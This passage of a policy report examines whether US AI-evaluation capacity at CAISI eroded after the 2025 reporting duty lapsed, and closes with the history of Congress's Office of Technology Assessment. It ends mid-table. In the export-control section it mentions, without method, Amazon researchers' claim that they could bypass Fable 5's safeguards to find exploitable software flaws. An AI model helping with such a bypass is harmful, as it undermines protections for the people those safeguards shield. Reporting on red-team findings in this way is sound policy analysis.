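Individual skills also fade at very different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted forgetting rates to people in four fields who had come to rely on tools such as autopilots and chatbots. Pilots lost their skills slowly, and students lost exam knowledge quickly. The paper reports a difference of about 25-fold, but the pilots' rate is per month and the students' is per 90-minute session, so the two can't be compared directly. The ordering is more useful than the numbers. An evaluator's general programming skill may last for years, while familiarity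 with the quirks of one company's models may last only until the next release.

No published study appears to measure forgetting among AI evaluators, though it would not be hard to do. An agency could keep a copy of an open-weight model, have a team test it, and have the same team repeat the test after six months on other duties. A lower score the second time would reflect lost skill, since the model would not have changed.

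### Why officials might stop learning

Officials also choose how much to learn. Gailmard and Patty (2007) modeled this choice in *Slackers and Zealots*. In their model, expertise takes effort to acquire and is useful only in government work. Officials who do not care about policy never acquire it, because they gain nothing from better decisions. Those who do care will acquire it if they expect the legislature to give them discretion and expect to keep their jobs long enough to use what they learn. The legislature can therefore have expert officials only if it accepts officials with policy goals of their own.

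A simplified version shows how much security affects an official's decision to learn. Let c be the one-time effort of mastering a subject, b the value to the official of each year of acting on it, and s the chance that the official will still have the job and the discretion a year later. The official can expect 1/(1 − s) years of use, so mastering the subject is worthwhile if b/(1 − s) is greater than c. The expected use is ten years when s is 0.9 and two years when s is 0.5. If c equals the value of five years of use, the official will learn in the first case but not in the second, even if information arrives at the same rate in both.

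A lapse can weaken officials' reason to become experts in two ways. It removes decisions in which they could have used their knowledge, and it shows them that a program can end suddenly. But the American duty never gave BIS much discretion. The bureau could ask questions but had no say over whether a company could release an AI model. By the logic of the theoretical model, BIS staff had only a modest reason to become experts even while the duty was in force.

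The same logic suggests that expertise on frontier AI should now be growing at the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director decides which models the framework covers and can use knowledge of models' cyber abilities directly in that decision. CAISI makes no comparable decision. Its staff have a reason to keep learning if other agencies and companies act on their findings, but that influence is informal, and a new director or White House could end it.

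Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise has no value outside government, which fits AI poorly. A person who can find the flaws in a frontier model can do the same work for the company that built it, usually at a much higher salary. Officials therefore have an additional reason to learn, which their theory leaves out, and a reason to leave once they have learned.

### Who leaves first

Departures to industry are not random, because companies recruit for skill. The people who can leave most easily are often the ones an agency most needs to keep. If two members of a ten-person team hold 40 percent of its know-how, the team loses 40 percent when those two leave, compared with an average of 20 percent when two people leave at random. The forgetting model does not capture this difference, because it applies one constant rate of decay regardless of who holds the know-how.

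Brachet and David studied ambulance companies and separated two causes of organizational forgetting, the decay of skills among workers who stay and the loss of workers who leave. Both had sizable effects, and the effect of turnover was twice as large. Ambulance crews resemble AI evaluators more closely than shipbuilders do, since crews and evaluators both apply skilled judgment to a new case each time. But paramedics follow standard protocols that new recruits can study, and AI evaluators mostly lack these, so turnover could hurt an evaluation office even more.

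When an expert leaves, the agency also loses that person's working relationships. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists decaying social networks among the reasons organizations forget, along with lost records and obsolete technology. An evaluation office's network might include an engineer at a developer who can explain an odd result, or a chemist at a national laboratory who can tell whether a model's answer would work. A successor can inherit the contact list, but the engineer may be less frank with a stranger.

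Whether a lapse causes experts to leave is less clear. Government can give evaluators information about all the major developers, which no single company can. If that information comes from required reports, ending them makes the government job less attractive, and the people with the best offers elsewhere leave first. If it comes from testing models under voluntary agreements, a lapse might change little. Pay, politics and relocation can also drive experts away, as happened when the US Agriculture Department moved two research offices out of Washington in 2019.

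### Tests that models outgrow

An evaluation agency's expertise also goes out of date because the models it studies keep improving. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had checked. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33 percent of them. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test because many of the problems that models still failed had faulty answer checks, and models had been trained on solutions to the problems.

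Security tests have aged as quickly. Academic researchers released Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5 percent without hints. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the Cybench tasks the company used. After that, an evaluator could not have told from Cybench scores which of two frontier models had the more dangerous hacking skills.

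An agency also loses ability as its tests go stale. Let F be the share of its tests that can still distinguish between frontier models. What the agency can find out depends roughly on its know-how, K, multiplied by F, because it needs both useful tests and people who can run them properly. Assume, for illustration, that half the tests go stale each year, that know-how fades at Benkard's rate of 4 percent a month, and that the agency neither practices nor writes new tests. After one year it has 61 percent of its know-how and 50 percent of its useful tests, which leaves 31 percent of its original ability. After two years it has about 9 percent.

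The assumed rate at which tests go stale is a guess from two examples, and the multiplication is a simplification. An agency can recover from stale tests if it keeps staff skilled enough to write new ones. Without those staff, it has little way to recover. Writing new tests takes a lot of expert labor, though, as it did for DualChem.

Knowledge of particular models also goes out of date. Lockheed built two closely related versions of the L-1011 airliner in the same plants, and Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience from one carried over to the other. The figure might be higher or lower for successive generations of an AI model. If a new generation responds to different prompts and uses different tools, an evaluator's knowledge of the last one becomes less useful even if the evaluator forgets nothing.

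Models outgrow tests whether or not companies report to the government, but a lapse in reporting can delay the replacement of outdated tests. A developer usually knows months before release that its new model has nearly perfect scores on a standard test. If it has to report its internal results, an agency can retire that test and start on a harder one while the model is still in development. Without the report, the agency may find out only when it tests the model itself, with a few weeks to replace a test that took months to write. Voluntary early access helps, but the 2026 order limits it to 30 days, which is a short time to build a new benchmark.

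### Do reports make anyone an expert?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that required disclosure can make an agency less capable. When American agencies write rules, they must consider what interested parties submit, and the law does little to limit the amount. A well-funded industry can therefore overwhelm officials with technical material. The officials spend their time processing it, groups with less money give up trying to follow, and the industry gains influence over the outcome without having to persuade anyone. Wagner calls this information capture.

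A developer can use its own AI model to produce a thousand pages of accurate but unhelpful test documentation in an afternoon. An office with a dozen specialists might then spend its week reading the documents instead of testing the models. If evaluators learn mainly by testing, as Cohen and Levinthal's account suggests, reading so many reports would slow their learning, and a lapse in required disclosures could even help them.

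The reporting scheme that lapsed in 2025 was too small to overwhelm BIS. The agency expected at most 15 companies to qualify, so the proposed quarterly rule would have produced no more than 60 sets of answers a year. If an engineer needed two weeks to read each set, ask follow-up questions and compare it with the others, the work would have required between two and three full-time engineers. BIS would also have written the questions, so companies would have had less freedom to choose what to send than the industries Wagner describes have in a rulemaking.

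Wagner's argument also depends on how expert the reader is. An experienced evaluator can tell within an hour that a report leaves out the most important test, an omission that a novice may still miss after a month. Overload therefore results partly from low absorptive capacity, and renewed reporting would burden an agency that has already lost its experts more than it would help.

Testing models cannot replace comparing every developer's answers to the same questions, but nobody has measured how much officials learn from that comparison. CAISI's record since January 2025 is the closest available evidence, because the agency kept evaluating models after developers' required reports stopped. However, its staff may never have seen those reports.

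## What happened to the US AI testing center after the reporting duty ended?

When President Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025, CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, could still learn about frontier models through its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The trade publication MeriTalk dates these agreements to August 2024, and they did not depend on what companies told BIS. If evaluators become expert mainly by working with models, the office should have kept its expertise for as long as developers gave it access. The next two years do not test that idea cleanly, because CAISI also faced a threatened mass dismissal, received a new mission, lost two directors and was limited in what it could publish.

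### Threatened cuts and a new mission

In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, with less protection against dismissal than other federal staff. CAISI was only 15 months old, so it probably employed many of them. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites an Axios report that the layoffs might "gut" CAISI. They would also have reversed a hiring drive. The Biden administration had planned to bring more than 500 AI specialists into government between September 2024 and September 2025, and had reported 250 hires by October 2024. Frazier expected the damage to outlast the layoffs, because experts considering government work would now doubt that the job was secure.

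Frazier argues that an administration that wants faster AI progress still needs NIST's staff, even if they are more cautious about AI than it is. NIST does not set AI strategy, and its staff do the technical work that other officials' policies require. In 2026, the White House that had planned the cuts came to want frontier models tested, which gives this argument some support.

Frazier was writing about a plan, and CAISI's later record does not suggest that the office was gutted. The institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem benchmark, in the same month as the planned layoffs. According to FedScoop, Scale had experience in building tests, while the government knew the risks and chose chemistry as the first subject. The partnership survived the changes of administration and mission, although it took 20 months to produce its first benchmark.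 It is less clear how much of the know-how ended up inside government. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests repeatedly in any field that officials cared about. If Scale does most of the building, CAISI has gained a benchmark but may not have learned how to build another itself.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office and gave it a new purpose. He complained about regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The office seemed likely to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up, but it kept testing models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, and NIST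 says it renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

CAISI continued its research under the new mission, which mainly changed what it studied. In the Action Plan, the administration directed the center to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting serious security weaknesses. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

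CAISI's staff also wrote down some of their methods during this period. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 31, 2026, covers tests of language models and AI agents. NIST lists two companion documents. One argues that evaluators should explicitly state the statistical model they use to analyze their results, and the other collects what practitioners know about studying AI systems after deployment. Such documents reduce how much expertise an office loses when a skilled evaluator resigns, and a collapsing office would be unlikely to have time to write them.

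### Five developers and forty evaluations

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. NIST had already counted three in slides it prepared in March, so one of the new agreements may have predated the announcement. The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

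By then, NIST said, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the count begins with the first agreements in August 2024. Research on organizational forgetting suggests that an evaluation team needs practice, and CAISI kept getting it fairly regularly for 15 months after the government stopped requiring reports.

The number refers to evaluations that CAISI completed, and the public has seen only a few of them. As of May 2026, NIST's list of the center's announcements included only three assessments of particular models: a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute from before the renaming, the DeepSeek study of September 2025, and a study of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST did not say how many of the 40 predate January 2025 or how much work an evaluation involved, which could range from a single run of automated benchmarks to weeks of red-teaming.

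Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The testing seems to have continued. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still evaluating frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

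### Two directors in three months

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns on learning of the Anthropic connection. The Trump administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. In Mitchell's milder account, the administration changed its plan to appoint Burns, and a note on the article withdraws its earlier statement that Burns would "leave" CAISI. On either account, the center lost a director who had worked at a frontier developer and could have told its staff how such a company trains and tests its models.

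Chris Fall, appointed a week after the Post's report, had a different background, having spent nearly four years as a vice president at the research nonprofit MITRE and earlier run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to MeriTalk. By July 20 Fall had also left. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios but did not explain the circumstances, Johnson notes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST.

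Testing does not appear to have stopped after either departure. CAISI finished one of its more substantial public assessments on July 8, just before Fall left. But a director signs agreements, argues for money and defends unwelcome findings, which evaluators cannot easily do themselves. An acting director who also runs an entire measurement agency has little time for this work. The center still had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried.

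### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the order into effect. Five months later the Associated Press wrote without qualification that the center had stopped publishing its research.

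The center continued to publish model assessments and guidance after the reporting duty ended. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same month, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It later assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. In October the center recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. On November 24 it issued draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22, 2027.

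None of these publications assesses an American model. The simplest explanation that fits both accounts is that the halt covers results from models that American developers lend to the center, but not general guidance or assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The list has no model assessment between June 9 and July 17, so officials may instead have paused all model reviews and relaxed the pause after five weeks. The reports of the instruction rely on unnamed sources, so its exact terms are uncertain. In either case, the Associated Press's sentence is too broad, though it is right about the models that most concern American readers.

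Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a June 26 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should test models for security threats, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it.

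In an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own Action Plan had directed it to do that research. The main findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with the complaint, since they cover the model's capabilities, safeguards and security but do not mention censorship. Khanna asked whether CAISI would still test for it. The answer matters for expertise because evaluators stay in practice only if they keep running the tests, even if the results are secret.

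NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best public evidence of what CAISI's staff could do in the summer of 2026. They finished it 22 days after the model's release. According to the assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. To make these comparisons, CAISI needed comparable results for American models and a way to combine many tests into one measure.

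The measure CAISI used works like a chess rating. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 100-point lead multiplies them by the fourth root of ten, about 1.8. If one model solves half its tasks, a model rated 100 points higher should solve about 64 percent of them. CAISI also published the statistical uncertainty of its ratings. The staff who did this work had kept their tools and routines in order, regardless of what was happening to their directors.

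### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the Journal's report, the government had to decide whether a model was dangerous, and it gave CAISI's evaluators little say. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June as a public version of its Mythos-class models, with safeguards to limit its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, was for approved security organizations. On June 12 the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. In response, Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call this the most significant US government intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

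The decision rested on claims from private companies. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the government's concern was tied to a report from Amazon, whose researchers claimed they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed the report's significance, saying the problem did not give ordinary users the more sensitive abilities it reserved for Mythos. CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* further weakened the case for controls by reporting that the abilities described in the private reports were already available in older commercial models and in Chinese ones.

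CAISI was in a position to help settle that argument by comparing Fable 5 with older models on the same tests, as it was about to do with GLM-5.2. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that someone briefed Fall on the model's capabilities. CAISI has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluators agreed with Amazon. That means they also cannot tell whether the government ignored a warning that the evidence was thin or had no need of a second opinion.

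Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It describes a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had kept the June order voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the bureau that had sent AI companies the 2024 survey, also took part in the early discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday, which suggests the detailed technical discussion came after the first decisions.

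The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", around 100 organizations, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported problem more than 99 percent of the time. Wingrove and Metz could not establish which steps had satisfied the government in the first stage of the talks. Nextgov's account of the second stage does not mention any test of the filter by CAISI.

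The controls also damaged the government's own access to Mythos. The NSA, which had been using the latest version, was among the organizations affected. Ten days earlier, Trump had made the NSA one of the agencies that decide which models the new federal framework covers, so the controls interfered with hands-on work at an agency that needed to know what such models could do.

The evidence from this case suggests that information did not flow properly within the government. The government had at least two sources on Fable 5, a private report and its own evaluators' tests, and it acted mainly on the private report. Under a reporting duty like the one that lapsed in 2025, officials might have learned of Anthropic's own red-team results earlier, but the duty would not have required anyone in the White House to consult CAISI about them.

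### The move toward the White House

In July, accounts of the center's influence differed. Johnson described it as a "key hub" for assessing threats from AI, and wrote that the White House had elevated its work as a way to judge which models represent a leap in capability. Transformer thought the center had lost influence, but also noted reports that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary framework. These accounts could both be right, because officials may plan to rely on an office for routine testing and still exclude it from decisions in an emergency.

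By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around April, the month Burns lost the director's job.

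In November, the Associated Press described an informal request for the three to report to a White House office, but did not say whether they had moved or whether others had been asked. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

The effect on the center's expertise depends on what the three officials do now. If they still direct the testing, the change could fix the weakness that the Fable episode exposed, because people who understand the evaluations would be present when the White House makes decisions. If they spend their days in policy meetings, CAISI has in effect lost three of its senior people, though none resigned. In a small office, that could matter more than losing a director, because junior evaluators probably bring odd results to them.

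### Money and staff compared with the United Kingdom

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly because they count different sources of money. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Figures of $20 million and $100 million come from proposed legislation, and the center had not received that money when Transformer wrote.

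The comparisons with UK AISI differ for the same reason. The Associated Press says CAISI gets about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and Transformer says UK AISI gets almost six times as much as CAISI. If CAISI's budget is taken as $10 million and $15 million respectively, both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, so on the higher figure for CAISI, it has up to twice as much money per employee to spend on salaries, computing power or outside experts.

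The difference seems to affect the results of testing. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, as Transformer points out. This is the most direct evidence that CAISI's testing may be weak, but there are other possible explanations. CAISI might have shared its findings confidentially with the companies or other agencies, particularly if they concerned classified matters. A larger team also finds more flaws than a smaller one of equal skill.

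The gap with Britain is also a poor measure of decline, because it only shows that CAISI is behind now. Showing that CAISI's skill eroded would require comparing its work in 2026 with its work in 2024. CAISI has been small throughout, and the loan raises its 2026 funding above its appropriation. But a two-year loan is a weak basis for hiring people whom the center wants to keep for ten years.

Funding explains the gap in output between CAISI and UK AISI better than it explains the gap in influence. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on defending their networks. British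 ministers can therefore hear evaluators' views even though no law requires them to listen. CAISI officials' move to the White House might create a similar connection, but the halt in publication would make it harder for outsiders to check what they tell the president.

### Did the center's expertise erode?

The table sorts these events by the flow of information and the part of CAISI's technical capacity that each affected.

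| Date | Event | Flow of information | Part of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of the federal reporting duty | Inward flow to BIS stopped | No known effect at CAISI |
| February 2025 | Plan to dismiss 497 NIST employees | No direct effect | Threat to people |
| June 2025 | New name and mission | No direct effect | Change in routines, with more work on Chinese models |
| April to July 2026 | Departure of two directors | No direct effect | Loss of people |
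| May 2026 | Agreements with five developers | Inward flow grew | More access |
| June 2026 | Instruction to stop publishing model reviews | Outward flow shrank, then partly resumed | No direct effect |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Internal flow had little effect on the decision | Temporary loss of access at the NSA |
| October 2026 | Plan for three officials to report to the White House | Internal flow took a new route | Possible loss of people from testing |
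| October to November 2026 | DualChem benchmark and draft uplift guidance | Outward flow continued | New tools and routines |

Only the first event was a lapse in required disclosure, and it had no known effect on the center's staff, tools, access or routines. Several of the later events reduced CAISI's authority and influence or kept it short of money, but the table has no column for these effects.

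The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" and contradictory impulses on regulation undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. This is consistent with the planned NIST layoffs, the loss of two directors and the departures that the Associated Press reported in November. But the argument is about the whole government, and an administration can weaken other agencies while its AI testing center holds up.

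Transformer argues instead that CAISI kept the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. It reports that people in Washington regard the center's technical staff as some of the strongest in the government, and names Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety. Reputation is weak evidence, particularly when some of it comes from unnamed people who deal with the center. But the other evidence up to July also suggests that CAISI kept its expertise. It had tested models regularly and signed up more developers, and it could assess a new Chinese model in about three weeks.

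The record through the summer of 2026 points more toward the center keeping its expertise than losing it. After July the evidence is thinner. The guidance on uplift studies and incidents shows that someone at the center is still writing down methods, but it draws partly on work from earlier months, and Scale AI did much of the work on DualChem. The Associated Press did not say how many people had left, what their jobs were or why they left. A few departures from a team of this size could remove a whole specialty, and the public probably wouldn't notice until a model turned out to be more capable than CAISI had reported.

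CAISI had never depended on the lapsed reports, so its survival does not show that the lapse was harmless. Its case suggests that an office can keep its testing skills for at least a year and a half on voluntary access alone. It provides little evidence about BIS, which lost its reason to question companies. CAISI's skills also did not replace the information that the government stopped receiving.

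The end of the reporting duty did not erode CAISI's expertise, but being ignored still could. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials stop investing in knowledge when they no longer expect to use it. CAISI's evaluators tested Fable 5, but other people decided what to do about it, and the evaluators cannot publish most of what they find about American models. If the departures that the Associated Press reported include evaluators who left for these reasons, loss of influence has begun to erode the center's expertise.

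## What did Congress lose when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment?

CAISI's record since the reporting duty ended covers less than two years, which is too short to show the effects of a lasting loss of expertise or how long it takes to repair. A longer case is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which explained new technology to the United States Congress for more than two decades. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 and has never reopened it.

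### How OTA made a study

Congress created OTA in 1972 because many members felt unable to question the president's experts. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the expertise of executive agencies. Those agencies proposed many of the new technology programs, and their own staff then testified in favor of them.

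A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one, sometimes on behalf of the committee's minority party. OTA answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber. The board could also request studies, as could OTA's director after consulting the board.

OTA's staff then defined the question, assembled a panel of outside experts and hired contractors for the specialized parts. Groups with a stake in the subject took part, and outside reviewers checked the draft. The final report gave Congress options and the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one.

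OTA was small for an agency that covered subjects ranging from energy to missile defense. Congress capped it at 143 permanent employees for its last ten years. Its 1995 budget was $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, more than three times what Congress now appropriates for CAISI. It produced about 750 publications, roughly 34 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

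With 143 people, OTA could not employ a specialist in every subject, so its staff needed to know which questions would help a committee, whom to ask, and whether the answers were sound.

A dispute over missile defense shows how much depended on that judgment. In 1984 OTA published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter that was skeptical of the space weapons President Reagan hoped would shield the country from missiles. Experts from the program's own office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised against withdrawing it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense.

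Most members of Congress could not have resolved the physics questions themselves, so they had to decide whether to trust OTA's choice of reviewers. The government never deployed the space-based beam weapons that Carter examined. This is some evidence that OTA's judgment was sound, although the end of the Cold War also weakened the case for building them.

### The arguments for closing it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising, in the Contract with America, to shrink Congress itself, and OTA was an easy target. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a 1995 article, found that OTA's critics were repeating objections that others had raised before the office existed. The Senate Republican Policy Committee, for example, expected the Congressional Research Service to take over many of OTA's duties.

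Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had science staff who could do the same work.

The years after the closure are the best test of Packard's argument, and they mostly count against it. GAO published no technology assessment until November 2002. The Congressional Research Service mostly answers requests within hours, days or weeks, and never took on studies like OTA's. Packard was right that Congress had other sources of technical advice. In fiscal year 2018, before it had a dedicated science team, GAO (2019) gave 34 committees nearly 200 products on science and technology. But much of GAO's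 work examines how well agencies run existing programs, while OTA's task was to warn Congress early about a technology's effects.

Critics had a stronger case when they complained that OTA was slow. Its full studies often took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, recalled that reports often came out well after Congress had decided. OTA's staff helped members who could not wait by giving briefings and testimony. The House committee that wanted to close OTA suggested that the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, could fill in, but their studies also took 18 months on average, and arranging the contract for one often added six to nine months.

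Cost was a weak reason to close OTA completely, because Congress had a cheaper option. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving the office into the Congressional Research Service, cutting about a quarter of its jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service, and the final law closed OTA. Closure saved $15 million a year more than Houghton's plan would have.

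Bias is the hardest charge to assess. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of concentrating on issues that interested Senator Ted Kennedy, a Democrat. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called its work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted". Democrats controlled the House from the time OTA began work until 1995, so Republicans had some reason to be suspicious even though OTA's board was evenly split between the parties.

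The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues instead, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), a book-length study of OTA, that the agency learned to be neutral in order to survive. It served many committees and both parties, and taking sides with one would have lost it the support of the others. This strategy may also have left OTA with many satisfied users but few members of Congress willing to fight for it, which would explain how Packard could praise its work and argue for closing it in the same speech.

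### What the closure ended and what it left in law

Congress closed OTA through its annual spending bill, giving the office $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and left the 1972 statute in place. The funding stopped in February 1996. The statute still lets OTA's board issue subpoenas and requires federal agencies to give the office information on request, but nobody can use these powers because the board has no members and the office has no staff.

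OTA's reports survived its closure. Princeton University keeps them online, and Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2006 that many were still useful. But Congress arranged for the disposal of OTA's library, computers and records, and its employees left with severance pay. There seems to be no published count of where they went. Peter Blair, an assistant director, later became a senior executive at the National Academies and wrote a history of OTA. People like Blair kept their knowledge and Congress could still call them as witnesses, but it no longer had a team that was used to running studies together.

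### Who took over the work

Congress turned first to the National Academies. It had usually requested or required about 22 of their reports in each two-year Congress, but the number rose to 59 in 1997–98 before returning to its usual level by 2001–02. The Congressional Research Service suggests several explanations for the decline, including lower demand for scientific advice, tighter budgets and reports that did not suit lawmakers' needs. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, supported the last explanation in 2006, arguing that the academies usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do, whereas many members want a trustworthy account of their options.

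The Congressional Research Service (CRS) reorganized in 1999 and moved many of its science analysts into teams that covered subjects such as energy and health. Blair thought this greatly diluted CRS's coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it made their analysis more complete. Much of the best available account of OTA's aftermath comes from CRS itself, so its judgment of its own performance deserves some caution.

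GAO came closest to replacing OTA, though it started slowly. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO chose biometric technology for border control and consulted 35 outside experts with help from the National Academies. In 2004 the House rejected a $30 million proposal for a technology assessment center inside GAO. GAO published assessments irregularly, with none between April 2005 and July 2010 or between September 2011 and July 2015. By the end of 2018 it had published 14 assessments in 16 years.

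Supporters of OTA tried repeatedly to bring it back. A bill that Holt introduced in 2001 had 87 cosponsors but died in committee. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against giving OTA $2.5 million, about an eighth of its last full budget. The campaign came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final law left the money out.

In 2018, the House wanted a study of Congress's need for technical advice, while the Senate wanted to build up GAO, according to *GAO versus the ghost of OTA* by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favored reviving OTA. Congress did both. The study, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), recommended a new science adviser for Congress and stronger existing agencies. Thomas (2019) observed in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*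 that these recommendations made it harder to argue for bringing OTA back.

The review's panel had not compared GAO with a revived OTA, because it took Congress's support for GAO as a sign of what Congress wanted. Lawmakers asked the panel about this at a House Science Committee hearing, published as *Experts Needed* (2019). Panel member Michael McCord said it would be wrong to conclude that the panel thought reviving OTA was a terrible idea, but he doubted that a revived office could keep its support when "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

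The long gap did not by itself make it impossible to revive OTA. In 1995 Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, and restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million. Reviving OTA has not had majority support in both chambers at the same time. In 2024, *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office*, from Harvard's Ash Center, still devoted a chapter to building political support for Congress's scientific capacity.

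### GAO's science team since 2019

In January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 166 by late 2024, with plans for 175 in 2025. Its staff include 42 people with doctorates. Between 2019 and March 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings, which usually took three months each. In 2024 it also answered more than 90 requests for technical advice, some of them within a day.

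| | OTA in its last years | GAO's science team |
|---|---|---|
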